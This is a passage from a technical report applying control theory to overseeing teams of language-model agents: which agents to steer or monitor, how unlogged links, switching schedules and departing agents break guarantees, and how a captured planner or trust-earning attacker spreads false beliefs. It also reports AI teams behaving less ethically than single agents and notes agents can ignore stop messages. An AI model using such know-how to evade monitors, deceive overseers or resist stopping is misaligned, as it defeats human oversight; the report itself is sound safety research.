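The guarantee also doesn't limit how strong the messages must be, because a nonzero weight can be as close to zero as we like. A one-way chain needs only one driver for every choice of nonzero weights, but it can be one of the hardest arrangements to steer. In the earlier chain where each agent passed on half of what it received, moving the thirtieth agent by 1 took a message of over 500 million.

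This problem remains for the other agents even when the overseer drives almost all of them. In the 30-worker team, the overseer drives the planner and 29 workers and can reach the last worker only through the planner. If that worker responds as weakly as the Llama agents did on gun control, switching the planner from one extreme to the other eventually shifts the worker's opinion by only 0.02. The overseer would do better to write to that worker too.

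## When the record of who interacts is wrong or changes

A guarantee that holds for every choice of nonzero weights still depends on the graph being correct. Agents may ignore messages they receive or influence one another through files that nobody logs, and links may come and go while the team works. Any of these makes the real zero-nonzero pattern differ from the recorded one, which both Lin's test and the colouring test assume is correct.

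### Recorded links that carry no influence

*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two graphs that classical opinion models treat as one. The exposure graph has an arrow from j to i if agent i has received a message from agent j. The realised-influence graph shows how much agent i uses what it received. The two can differ because a language model has a limited context and may attend to only part of it.

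In their model, each reader gives every source a score, which is the reader's exposure to the source multiplied by the source's centrality in the network. The source's share of influence on the reader is then

score^(1/β) / (sum of score^(1/β) over all the reader's sources)

where β is the attention width. At β = 1 the shares are proportional to the scores, and smaller values concentrate influence on the top source. Suppose a reviewer reads four agents with scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1:

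| Attention width β | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Sources shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.946 | 0.053 | 0.001 | below 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 4 |

Every share is above zero, so the formula alone leaves the zero-nonzero pattern intact. But in the experiments, the software showed each reader only the fewest sources that together held 90% of its attention. The last column applies this cut-off. At β = 0.1, an overseer working from the exposure graph would draw arrows from four sources into the reviewer, but the software would not show the reviewer three of them.

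Narrow attention also tends to keep the links that help an overseer least. It favours central sources, so many agents depend on the same one, which creates dilations. If 31 agents without self-weights all message one another, the overseer needs one input signal by Lin's test. If one agent then becomes a hub, so that the other 30 read only the hub and the hub reads only one of them, a maximum matching contains two arrows and the overseer needs 29 signals.

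The main theorem that Liu, Zhang and colleagues prove concerns accuracy rather than control. Each agent starts with its own noisy estimate of some quantity, and the group ends with a weighted average of these estimates. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted estimates that would give the same accuracy. If every agent attends most to one hub, and the hub attends most to one other agent, sufficiently narrow attention keeps the effective sample size at 8 or below, however large the group is.

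Having agents read many others doesn't always help much. When links run both ways, the effective sample size approaches the full group size only if every agent reads the same number of others. For a planner and 30 workers who report back, the calculated limit is about 3.9.

The researchers tested the effect on HiddenBench, a set of reasoning problems, with 24 copies of Qwen2.5-7B that each held a different clue. A confidently wrong agent was at the hub. Widening the attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. In the deduction game Werewolf, with 16 agents, the gain was 61 points. When they removed the wrong agent, the collapse at narrow attention disappeared.

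One correction lowers the weight of any source that attracts more than its share of attention. With narrow attention, it raised accuracy over the discussion from 0.10 to 0.61 on HiddenBench, but only from 0.05 to 0.18 in Werewolf, which had fewer rounds.

The researchers set the attention width by choosing which messages each agent saw, so these experiments show how selective attention affects a group, but not how selective language models are when left alone. Because of that choice, the weights were also known unusually well. In a simpler test with numerical estimates, a linear equation using those weights explained 74% of the variation in the group's estimate.

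In many deployments, software trims what agents read, so an overseer could log what each agent was shown instead of what others sent it. This would remove the arrows for messages that never reached an agent's context, but not for messages that reached it but had no effect.

### Influence that the message log misses

Liu, Zhang and colleagues assume that influence runs only along recorded exposure. That assumption failed in the AI Village in 2025, when agents came to believe in an invented contact list through a shared file system, without any message about it.

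If the record omits a link, an overseer can wrongly conclude that a team isn't controllable. The network in the original software team's message log has a dilation, so the overseer concludes that the planner can't steer the coder and the reviewer separately. But if the reviewer also reads the coder's work in a shared repository, the team is controllable. The mistake leads the overseer to add an unnecessary input. It is more serious if the overseer also relied on that conclusion to rule out an attacker steering the whole team through a captured planner.

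A missing link can also make an overseer too confident. Suppose the coder starts afresh for each sub-task, while the reviewer keeps its last verdict in a notes file. Only the reviewer has a self-weight, so the determinant is c1·c2·s2, and the planner can steer the team for every choice of nonzero weights. Now suppose the coder can read the notes file too, and nobody has recorded this:

- coder(t+1) = 0.5 × planner(t) + 0.4 × reviewer(t)
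- reviewer(t+1) = 0.5 × planner(t) + 0.4 × reviewer(t)

The two agents now follow the same equation, so they agree from the first step on, whatever the planner sends. If the notes affect the coder with weight m, the determinant is c2·(c1·s2 − m·c2), which is zero here.

Lin's weaker guarantee still holds with the extra link, because setting m to zero restores the original, controllable team. The same reasoning applies to any extra link with a free weight. But m may not be free, since equal weights are quite plausible if the coder and the reviewer are copies of one model reading the same file.

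The next table shows which verdicts an overseer can still trust when the graph is wrong. "Weak" means Lin's guarantee, and "strong" means the colouring guarantee.

| Error in the graph | Weak: pass | Weak: fail | Strong: pass | Strong: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recorded link is dead | May be wrong | Still right | May be wrong | May be wrong |
| A real link is missing | Still right | May be wrong | May be wrong | May be wrong |

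A finding of strong structural controllability may not hold if the record omits a real connection or includes one that doesn't exist. The strong guarantee removes the need to know the sizes of the nonzero weights, but it makes the overseer more dependent on knowing exactly which weights are zero.

An overseer who knows about a shared file can add it to the graph as a node, with arrows from the agents that write to it and to the agents that read it. The file keeps its contents, so it also has a self-weight. But access permissions show only which agents could read the file, so it may remain unclear whether an arrow belongs in the graph.

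### Testing a graph with doubtful links

Jia and colleagues add a third kind of entry to the pattern, for a weight that may be either zero or nonzero. Their colouring test starts with every agent uncoloured and treats each input signal as a node that can colour its driver. A node, coloured or not, colours a recipient if

- that recipient is its only uncoloured one, and
- the link between them is certain.

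A doubtful link can therefore block a colouring step but can never supply one.

As in Trefois and Delvenne's test, the overseer runs the colouring once for an eigenvalue of zero and once for all nonzero eigenvalues. The first run uses the graph unchanged. For the second, the overseer gives every agent a self-arrow, marked certain if the agent has no self-weight and doubtful otherwise, because a self-weight might equal the eigenvalue. The team is controllable for every permitted choice of weights exactly when both runs colour every agent.

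One of their examples translates directly to a software team. The overseer drives the planner, the planner writes to the coder, and the reviewer writes to the planner. The coder and the reviewer have self-weights, but the planner does not. The overseer doesn't know whether the reviewer reads the coder's work.

1. In the first run, the input colours the planner. The reviewer's only uncoloured recipient is itself, so it colours itself. The planner then colours the coder, and the team passes.
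2. In the second run, the input colours the planner and the planner colours the coder. The reviewer is still uncoloured, and the only arrows into it, from the coder and from itself, are both doubtful. The colouring stops, and the team fails.

If the overseer confirms that the reviewer reads the coder's work, the coder can colour the reviewer and the team passes. The doubtful link is necessary here because without it the reviewer receives no input.

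In other teams, a doubtful link is a problem if it is present. For example, the planner in the earlier chain of planner, coder, tester and reviewer might also influence the reviewer directly. The table shows whether driving the planner alone guarantees control.

| Team and doubtful link | Link absent | Link present | Link unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, coder to reviewer | No | Yes | No |
| Chain with self-weights, planner to reviewer | Yes | No | No |
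| Chain without self-weights, planner to reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If one link is doubtful, an overseer could test both versions of the graph. Ten doubtful links give 1,024 versions, but the test by Jia and colleagues covers them all at once. Mousavi and colleagues also allow such links in their colouring, so an overseer can combine doubtful links with known limits on the self-weights.

Jia and colleagues point out that under Lin's weaker guarantee, a doubtful link counts like any other. This is mathematically correct, because zero is a single point among all possible weights, but it is poor advice for an overseer, who may think it quite likely that an agent ignores a message, making the link's weight zero.

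Adding free links never destroys structural controllability, which makes a safer procedure possible. The overseer first deletes every doubtful link and runs Lin's test. If the team passes, it passes whichever doubtful links are real. If it fails, the overseer restores all the doubtful links and tests again. If the team fails again, it is uncontrollable whichever doubtful links are real. If it passes only the second time, the answer depends on which doubtful links are real, so those are the links to investigate.

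An overseer may also be less sure of some links' weights than of others. *Partial Strong Structural Controllability* (Zhang and Xia, 2021) divides the nonzero weights into generic and unspecified ones. It requires the system to be controllable for almost all values of the generic weights and every nonzero value of the unspecified ones. An overseer might treat the weights that an attacker could set as unspecified. In the team with determinant c1·c2·(s2 − s1), an attacker who sets only c2 can prevent control only by cutting that link, whereas the earlier attacker prevented it by matching s2 to s1.

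### When weights change but links stay

The colouring guarantee still holds when weights change if the overseer has at least as many steps as there are agents. *Strong Structural Controllability and Observability of Linear Time-Varying Systems* gives an example with six nodes and two input signals. If the weights are constant, three steps are enough to reach any state, whatever their nonzero values. But if one input weight grows by a factor of √3 at each step, three steps are never enough for some values of the other weights, though six steps are always enough.

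An overseer with a deadline therefore has less assurance than one who can wait.

Lin's guarantee is less sensitive to changes in connection weights. *On the gap between the structural controllability of time-varying and time-invariant systems* (Poljak, 1992) compares how many dimensions the inputs can control in a limited number of steps when weights are constant and when they change. The numbers are equal for networks with a single input, for runs of two steps, and for runs with as many steps as nodes. With several inputs, they can differ for runs of three steps up to half the number of nodes. When they differ, the number must be higher for changing weights, because constant weights are a special case of changing ones.

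Change can help even with a single input when the weights are tied. Suppose a coder and a reviewer both have a self-weight of 0.8, so that with constant weights the planner can never separate them. The planner's first message concerns code, and influences the coder with weight 0.5 and the reviewer with weight 0.25. The second concerns acceptance criteria, and the two weights are the other way round. If both agents start at 0 and the planner is at 1 and then at −0.8, they end at

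- coder: 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (−0.8) = 0.2
- reviewer: 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.2

Both messages stay within the scale from −1 to 1. Dhayalkar's finding that wording changes an agent's response could thus let an overseer separate identical agents, but only if the overseer could predict which wording affects which agent.

Changing weights cause more trouble in continuous time. Hartung, Reißig and Svaricek show in *Necessary Conditions for Structural and Strong Structural Controllability of Linear Time-Varying Systems* that passing the strong test for constant weights no longer guarantees control, and failing the weak test no longer rules it out. In a two-node example from *Strong Structural Controllability and Observability of Linear Time-Varying Systems*, the first node grows at rate 1 by itself and the second keeps its state. If the input's effect on the first node grows at the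 same rate, the first node's state divided by eᵗ always changes by the same amount as the second node's state. Control fails because no input can alter the difference between these two quantities. Agents that take turns fit the discrete-time version better, so this matters mainly when an overseer uses a result from a continuous-time paper.

All these results assume that the weights can vary with time but don't depend on the inputs. If an agent trusts others more when their opinions are close to its own, the overseer's messages change the weights as well as the opinions. Suppose a coder at 1 averages its opinion equally with the planner's, but ignores any opinion more than 0.5 away from its own. A planner at −1 would bring the coder to 0 in one step without that threshold, but with it the coder ignores the planner. To bring the coder to 0, the planner has to express opinions of 0.5, 0.25,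 0 and −0.25 in turn, which takes four steps.

In this case, the link stops carrying influence exactly when the overseer pushes hardest, and a test based on the graph can't detect this. This may not matter much in practice, since giving extra weight to like-minded neighbours hardly improved Probine and colleagues' predictions of what language-model agents would do.

### When links come and go

In Du and Chan's scheme, a language model can reset the weights between subsystems, or change which subsystems interact, at each call. The settings stay fixed between calls. Control theorists call this a switched system. A team of agents behaves similarly if different agents exchange messages in different rounds.

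A team can be controllable over several rounds even if it isn't controllable in any one of them. Suppose the planner writes to the coder in odd rounds and to the reviewer in even rounds, with weight 0.5, and both recipients have a self-weight of 0.8. One recipient gets no message in each round, so neither round's graph is controllable on its own. But if both recipients start at 0 and the planner's state is 1 in the first round and −1 in the second, the coder moves to 0.5 and then 0.4, while the reviewer ends at −0.5. If the planner wrote to both in every round, it couldn't steer them separately, because their self-weights are equal.

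*The fundamental advantages of temporal networks* (2016) makes the same point with a three-node network and then measures the advantage in real data. For a record of face-to-face contacts, a network that followed the order of the contacts became controllable after 71 time steps, or about 20 hours. A static network became controllable only after the researchers merged 185 steps, or about two days of contacts. They note that this advantage isn't guaranteed in every network. Still, the possibility of faster control is a reason for an overseer to keep the timestamps in a message log instead of merging everything into one graph.

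Conversely, every round can pass the test while the run as a whole fails. Suppose no agent has a self-weight and the overseer drives the planner.

- In odd rounds, the planner writes to the coder and the coder to the reviewer.
- In even rounds, the planner writes to the reviewer and the reviewer to the coder.

Each round's graph is a one-way chain, which is controllable for every choice of nonzero weights. But after an odd round, the reviewer's opinion comes from the coder's previous opinion, which came from the reviewer's opinion a round earlier. The two agents pass the same old opinion back and forth, scaled by the weights, and the planner's messages never affect it. An agent that hears from the planner loses the message in the next round without passing it on.

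A controllability result based on the links at one moment assumes those links last, so it applies only if they stay in place long enough for the inputs to take effect. If inputs need three steps to travel down a chain of agents and the links change after one, the result doesn't apply.

Liu, Lin and Chen (2011), in *Structural Controllability of Switched Linear Systems*, give a test that seems to avoid this problem. They draw a union graph containing every link that is ever active. If it passes Lin's two conditions, the switched system is structurally controllable. The alternating team passes this test too, because the paper's definition of control lets the controller choose the order of the switching as well as the inputs. An overseer who could keep the odd-round links for three rounds in a row would have full control.

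The union-graph test therefore suits an overseer who runs the messaging software, but not one who has to accept whatever order the agents choose. A group of agents can also be controllable without passing the test, because the union graph doesn't show that the planner can send different messages to the coder and the reviewer when it writes to them in different rounds. Liu, Lin and Chen correct this by colouring each link according to its subsystem and counting an agent as a separate source in each subsystem.

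For one class of multi-agent systems, *Graph-Theoretic Characterizations of Structural Controllability for Multi-Agent System with Switching Topology* (2012) proves that the condition for structural controllability is that the union graph is connected.

An overseer who can't choose the order in which links become active needs a test that accounts for it. *Phase transition in the controllability of temporal networks* (2013) uses paths whose links are active one after another along the path. A set of agents is structurally controllable at a given time if separate paths of this kind lead to them from the overseer's inputs within the number of steps available. Two paths are separate if they never pass through the same agent at the same time. In the alternating team, no such path from the planner ends at the reviewer after an odd round.

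That test doesn't count paths that wait at an agent. *Higher-order models capture changes in controllability of temporal networks* (2017) adds links from each node to itself at the next step, so that nodes can keep their state when no other node writes to them. If the coder in the alternating team has a self-weight, a message can reach it in one odd round, stay there during the even round, and go on to the reviewer in the next odd round. The planner then controls the team for almost all weights.

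These path tests require the whole sequence of links. If a developer has fixed the schedule, the overseer can run the tests in advance. If agents choose whom to write to as they go, the overseer can only establish afterwards whether control was possible.

### When agents leave

When one agent leaves, several links can disappear at once. In *Enhancing Resilience of Strong Structural Controllability in Leader-Follower Networks*, Schmidtke and Stursberg (2025) look for links that an overseer can add in advance so that the strong guarantee still holds after an agent leaves. For each agent, they list the others that could colour it across all possible colouring orders. They call an agent critical if only one other agent could colour it, because the guarantee fails if that other agent leaves.

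The overseer can fix this by driving more agents. Adding a link can take less effort, but it has to be the right link. For example, suppose the overseer drives a planner and a supervisor. The planner writes to the coder, the coder writes to the reviewer, and the supervisor writes to no one. The reviewer is critical because only the coder can colour it.

- If the supervisor starts writing to the reviewer, either the coder or the supervisor can colour the reviewer. The guarantee now survives if the coder leaves.
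- If the planner starts writing to the reviewer instead, the team loses the guarantee at once when self-weights can be anything, as the earlier chain did, even though nobody has left.

Schmidtke and Stursberg prove a general condition for networks with two-way links. A new link from a coloured agent to a critical one works exactly when other agents can colour all the first agent's existing neighbours before the critical one needs colouring. Such a link preserves the present guarantee but can shorten another agent's list. It may therefore make the team safer in one place and more fragile elsewhere.

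They counted suitable links from drivers to critical agents in random networks of 20 agents, averaging over ten networks for each number of drivers:

| Drivers | Critical agents | Suitable links | Suitable links that shorten no other list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible | 7.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One more | 5.8 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Two more | 3.6 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| Three more | 2.1 | 5.2 | 3.0 |

With the smallest set of drivers, there was almost never a useful link to add, because every driver was already needed to colour another agent. Having one spare driver made a large difference. An overseer who expects agents to leave should therefore use more than the minimum number of drivers. The results on control energy also suggest this.

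In a network of 30 agents with ten drivers, Schmidtke and Stursberg found one new link that protected a critical agent against losing the only neighbour that could colour it. The search took 60 milliseconds. An existing method that adds drivers took about four seconds and chose 12, and an exact search for the smallest such set hadn't finished after an hour. The 12 drivers keep the guarantee whichever single agent leaves, but the added link covers only one particular departure, so an overseer would have to repeat the search for each remaining critical agent.

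## Smaller oversight goals that need less knowledge of the weights

So far, the goal has been full control, which would let an overseer bring a team to any joint state. Most of those states are useless to an overseer, such as one where the coder is committed to a flawed plan and the reviewer approves it. The overseer also has to know the team's current state and choose a better one before working out any messages, and Lin's theorem helps with neither. Nor does full control keep the team out of bad states on the way to the chosen one. In the first steering example with self-weights, the coder passed through 7.5 on its way to 1.

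Several more modest goals depend less on the weights, and some don't depend on them at all.

### Drawing a whole team to one position

Rahmani and colleagues showed that an uncontrollable team can still follow leaders that never move. An overseer might therefore correct a false belief that every agent shares by having one agent hold the right position and keep repeating it. Abedini and colleagues use a result from Friedkin and Johnsen to show that this works if the other agents average what they hear with their own opinions and have no lasting pull towards a view of their own. They all eventually adopt the fixed agent's position, as long as a path of arrows leads from that agent to each of them.

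An average can't be further from the fixed position than the furthest opinion that went into it, so the largest distance from the fixed position never grows. If every weight on the paths from the fixed agent is at least δ, each of the N agents takes at least a fraction δ^(N−1) of its opinion from the fixed agent over N − 1 steps, so the largest distance shrinks by at least that fraction.

This argument doesn't require the weights to be constant or to differ from one another, so it also covers copies of one model. Suppose a coder and a reviewer each give weight 0.4 to their own opinion, 0.4 to the other's and 0.2 to the planner's. Both follow the same equation, so the planner can never steer them to different opinions. But it can still move both toward its own. If the planner stays at 1 and they start at −1 and 0, both are at −0.2 after one step and at 0.84 after ten.

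The weights still determine the speed. With a planner weight of 0.2, the remaining distance halves about every three steps. If the planner's weight were 0.02 and the two agents divided the rest equally, each halving would take about 34 steps.

### Agents with views of their own

The result fails if agents keep returning to a view of their own. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an agent gives weight γ to its starting view in every round. It divides the rest between its current opinion, which gets a share α, and its neighbours. If it hears only from a hub that never moves, it settles at

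(1 − ψ) × starting view + ψ × hub's position, where ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α)

The number ψ measures the agent's susceptibility to others. With γ = 0.05 and α = 0.8, ψ is about 0.79, so the agent stays about a fifth of the way back towards its starting view however long the hub persists. The 5% pull towards the starting view has such a large effect because the hub's pull is only 19% per round, and where the agent settles depends on the relative size of the two.

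A model's built-in bias works the same way as a starting view. This is why the hub in the earlier example could hardly change a Llama agent's view on gun control.

### Critics

Many teams include an agent whose job is to find fault, and its opinion may move away from the ones it hears. *Graph-Theoretic Agreement Framework for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Javed, 2026) represents this with negative weights. An agent that receives a negative link moves towards the opposite of the sender's opinion.

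Suppose the planner's opinion stays at 1, the coder averages the planner's opinion with its own, and the reviewer opposes the coder. The coder ends at 1 and the reviewer at −1 whatever the sizes of the weights, so the overseer only needs to know their signs.

This holds for any balanced network, meaning one where every cycle, ignoring the directions of the arrows, has an even number of negative links. The agents then fall into two camps, with positive links inside each camp and negative links between them. If we reverse the sign of every opinion in one camp, all the links become positive and the averaging argument applies again. The fixed agent's camp therefore ends at that agent's position, and the other camp ends at the opposite position.

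Suppose the reviewer also listens to the planner, with weight a, while opposing the coder with weight b. The three agents form a cycle with one negative link, and the reviewer settles at (a − b)/(a + b). This is 0.5 when a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, and −0.5 when the two weights are swapped. An overseer who knows only the graph and the signs of its links therefore can't predict the sign of the reviewer's final value.

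It is less clear what happens when such a team has no fixed agent. Javed predicts in the main text that unbalanced loops of critics will diverge or oscillate forever. But under the paper's equations their opinions decay to zero, and the appendix describes this decay for a generator and a critic. In Javed's experiments, five Llama 3 agents that all criticised one another kept oscillating, which matches the main text but not the equations. Their disagreement levelled off at a high value, and they solved none of the school mathematics problems, although a single agent solved 78%. Negative weights probably describe criticism only roughly, since a reviewer who finds a bug doesn't simply adopt the opposite opinion.

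### An intruder has the same reach

The averaging argument holds regardless of who controls the fixed agent. An intruder who captures the planner can therefore draw the team to a false belief, just as an overseer could draw it to a true one. Abedini and colleagues study the case of an attacker that never changes its belief.

They calculate the attacker's share, meaning how much of the group's final average opinion comes from the attacker's position. Let N be the number of agents and w the share of attention that the attacker gets from the agents that hear it. If all the other agents are equally susceptible, the attacker's share is

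- at the hub of a star: 1/N + (N − 1)ψ/N
- in a fully connected group: 1/N + (N − 1)wψ / (N(1 − ψ(1 − w)))
- at a leaf of a star: 1/N + wψ(1 + (N − 2)ψ) / (N(1 − ψ²(1 − w)))

For six agents, these formulas give the following shares:

| Susceptibility ψ | Attention w | Hub | Fully connected | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
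| 1 | any above 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The hub has the largest share and the leaf the smallest, except when ψ is 1. The hub's share doesn't depend on w because the leaves hear only from the hub. It does depend on ψ, because each leaf weighs the hub's opinion against its own view. In the last row, no agent has a fixed view and the attacker wins from any position, though more slowly from a leaf.

Experiments with six language models gave the same order. Abedini and colleagues measured how often agents in groups of six started with the right answer but ended with a wrong one, as a share of those that started right. The rate was 0.65 with the attacker at the hub, 0.33 in fully connected groups and 0.24 with the attacker at a leaf. They tested only attackers that defended wrong answers, so an overseer that argues for the truth might do better than these attackers did.

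Making the agents more stubborn protects them from an intruder but also makes them harder for the overseer to move. Adding agents similarly makes the group harder to move for anyone who speaks through a single node. Changing whom the agents trust is more promising because it can affect the overseer and the intruder differently.

Abedini and colleagues had the system's owner test each agent on ten questions with known answers, then tell the other agents how far to trust it. For Qwen3-235B, this cut the attack success rate from 0.22 to 0.03. An attacker who answered the test questions correctly and lied afterwards raised the rate to 0.61, but further checks at random times lowered it to 0.08. With the same checks, the rate for GPT-5 mini was 0.35, higher than the 0.19 measured with no defence and an attacker who didn't try to earn trust.

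### Steering only the agents that matter

Sometimes only a few agents matter, such as the release agent. Control theorists call a chosen set of agents target controllable if inputs can bring them to any combination of states, regardless of what happens to the others. To check this, we modify Kalman's test by keeping only the target agents' rows in the columns B, AB, A²B and so on, and checking that these rows are linearly independent.

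In the earlier team with one planner and 30 identical workers, the overseer could steer only 2 of 31 dimensions by writing to the planner. This is enough to control any single worker, or the planner and one worker together, but not two workers independently. The other 29 workers change too, so this suits an overseer who can accept side effects.

If all the weights are positive and a path leads from the overseer to a single target, the overseer can control that target whatever the weights' exact values, because effects that arrive by different routes can't cancel. This holds even if the weights aren't generic, although the overseer may have to send impractically strong messages.

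Several targets are harder to handle than one. Montanari, Duan and Motter (2023), in *Target Controllability and Target Observability of Structured Network Systems*, give two conditions that resemble Lin's. Each target must have a path from an input, and no set of targets may form a dilation when we keep only the paths from inputs to targets. Their theorem also needs an assumption that holds if every target has a self-weight. In that case no target can be part of a dilation, so the paths alone are enough to control the targets for almost all weights.

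Without self-weights, one input can control several targets in a tree only if they are all at different distances from the input. In the four-agent team, the planner writes to the coder and the reviewer, and the coder writes to the tester. Full control of this team takes two inputs, but writing to the planner is enough to control the planner, the coder and the tester together. It can't control both the coder and the reviewer, because they are equally far from the planner.

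If influence is equally strong in both directions, Li and colleagues can test exactly whether any set of targets is controllable, using only the paths and each target's immediate neighbours. The fewest inputs needed to control a given set of targets are hard to compute in general. Ramos and colleagues report that it is hard even to approximate the minimum more closely than a factor that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. Despite this difficulty, *Functional target controllability of networks* (2019) argues for studying targets because controlling a whole network is often unnecessary.

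### Choosing which agents to monitor

An overseer also needs to know what the agents currently believe. A system is observable if the overseer can work out its full state from the outputs of the monitored agents. Software can log every message, but people may have time to review only a few agents closely, so it matters which ones they choose.

If we reverse every arrow in the graph and replace each monitor with an input, the new system is controllable exactly when the original is observable. An overseer can therefore place monitors by running the matching method on the reversed graph.

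The best agents for an overseer to write to can be very different from the best ones to read. If a planner writes to 30 workers who don't reply, and all their self-weights differ, the overseer can in theory steer every agent by writing only to the planner. But a worker's opinion never reaches anyone else, so the overseer has to monitor all 30. If 30 workers instead report to a coordinator who sends nothing back, the overseer must write to every worker but could monitor the coordinator alone.

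Identical workers are a problem here too, because an overseer who reads only the coordinator's output can miss their drift. If the coordinator gives 30 copies equal weight, it receives only the sum of their reports, and that sum stays the same when two workers drift equally far in opposite directions.

As with steering, an overseer may need to know the states of only a few target agents. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (Montanari, Duan and colleagues, 2022) shows that if each target has a self-weight, the overseer can estimate their states as long as each has a path to a monitored agent. Finding the smallest set of monitors is NP-hard, but a simple method comes close by repeatedly picking the agent that can be reached from the most targets that don't yet have a path to a monitor.

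The mirror image breaks down for chosen agents, because estimating an agent's state can be harder than steering it. Suppose a coder and a reviewer both report to a monitored planner, and no agent has a self-weight:

planner(t+1) = 0.5 × coder(t) + 0.25 × reviewer(t)

If the planner is at 0.5, the coder could be at 1 and the reviewer at 0, or the coder could be at 0.5 and the reviewer at 1. In the reversed graph, where the planner writes to both, an overseer could easily set the coder's state and ignore the reviewer. The overseer can't ignore the reviewer when estimating the coder's state in the original graph, because the reviewer's unknown state also affects the planner's. If the coder has a self-weight and the reviewer doesn't, the planner's next state depends only on the coder, so the overseer can use it to estimate the coder's state. More generally, Montanari and colleagues prove that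 driver placement on the reversed graph gives valid monitor placement whenever every target has a self-weight.

The choice of test matters for agents without memory. *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability* (Montanari, Duan and Motter, 2024) gives an example that amounts to a planner writing to a coder who writes to a tester, with only the planner monitored. The planner receives no messages, so its output can't reveal the coder's opinion. Kalman's version of the test correctly fails this team, but the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus version passes it.

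An overseer can use these results to choose which states to monitor, but calculating the unmonitored states still takes the actual weights. An estimate from rough weights might at least serve as a check on what an agent reports. The 2022 paper uses estimates this way to detect false measurements in power grids.

An overseer who needs to steer the targets and estimate their states can sometimes solve the two problems separately. Montanari, Duan and Motter (2024), in *Duality between controllability and observability for target control and estimation in networks*, give conditions under which an overseer can design the steering rule and the estimation method independently, then combine them. With language models, an agent's messages may not reveal its state, a difficulty these papers don't cover. Javed points out that agents with different hidden instructions can send identical messages.

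### Accountability and feedback loops

Some researchers draw conclusions about oversight from the graph without trying to steer anything. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, ask when it is possible to assign responsibility for what a group of people and AI agents does. They require that

- only agents who affected an outcome bear responsibility for it,
- no agent's share exceeds the probability with which it could have foreseen the outcome,
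- at least one agent's share is above some minimum, and
- the shares add up to 1.

They consider feedback loops that include both people and AI agents. An agent's autonomy here is the fraction of its actions that fall outside human approval, multiplied by the fraction of its beliefs that its supervisor can't predict. Let Λ be the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop, and let n be the number of members in the smallest loop. According to the theorem, nobody can meet all four requirements if

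Λ > 1 − 1/n

The proof considers outcomes that only the members of the smallest loop affect. It bounds each member's foresight, and therefore its share of responsibility, by 1 − Λ, so the shares add up to at most n(1 − Λ). In a loop of one person and two agents with Λ = 0.8, which is above that loop's threshold of 2/3, the shares add up to at most 0.6, leaving at least 40% of the responsibility unassigned.

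The limit on foresight is doubtful. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive it from how little each member knows about the others, but a member can foresee a nearly certain outcome without knowing anything about the others. The theorem also has an odd consequence for design. A person and an agent who respond directly to each other have the lowest threshold, 1/2, and lengthening the loop raises it. Removing the person's ability to respond would put the team outside the theorem's scope, but it would do little to make anyone more accountable.

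The graph supplies only n. An overseer would still have to measure autonomy, which may be no easier than measuring weights.

### The order in which agents speak

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), Bajaj, Singh and colleagues argue that regulators should test the arrangement of agents as well as the models. They had four agents judge 5,760 invented credit applications. The agents played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, and spoke one after another in all 24 possible orders.

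With a small Llama model, the approval rate ranged from 67% when the risk manager spoke first to above 95% when the data scientist did. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the effect of speaking order. It also reports a spread of 59 points for small models, and for large ones it reports 14 points in one passage and more than 21 in another.

All 24 orders are one-way chains, and an overseer who writes to the first agent can control such a chain for every choice of nonzero weights. Lin's test and the colouring test therefore can't distinguish orders that gave very different results. The experiment suggests that the first speaker is a good place to intervene, because with large models, later agents agreed with earlier ones more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost no errors.

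When the four agents instead judged each application separately and a fifth made the decision, the order no longer mattered. But with the small model, this arrangement approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with low credit scores. Llama 70B approved 75% of the low-credit applications and 90% of the high-credit ones. This counts against the claim in the paper's full title that safety doesn't depend on model scale.

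### Naming a safety lead

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams met business goals better than single agents did, but behaved less ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause and tested remedies. Each team in the second study had a project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. The manager divided the work and instructed the coders, who shared a set of files.

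In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient, which was impossible with the data provided. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of Mythos Preview agents built the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two other models. On a second task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a team's behaviour on one task is a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

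The teams' main weakness on the sepsis task was that nobody took responsibility for the whole program. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix a harmful result when they found one. A group chat didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

Having the manager make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file, worked better. Averaged over the five models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points. A written safety specification raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. The combination was also the most reliable remedy for the recommender, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

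The group chat added links between all the agents, which can only help a team pass Lin's test. Naming a safety lead was more effective, but no test of the graph would detect it because it added no links: every coder could already edit the shared files. The lead also checks the current state of the program and knows what to aim for, both of which controllability leaves out. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models on cooperative teams, and a compromised lead could do a lot of damage with the same authority.

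### Stopping agents directly

All the steering methods in this report rely on agents responding to messages. Even the effect of a message asking the workers to stop depends on the weights, and a worker can ignore it. But an overseer who controls the software that runs the agents can stop running them without knowing the weights, using a linear model or getting the agents to agree.

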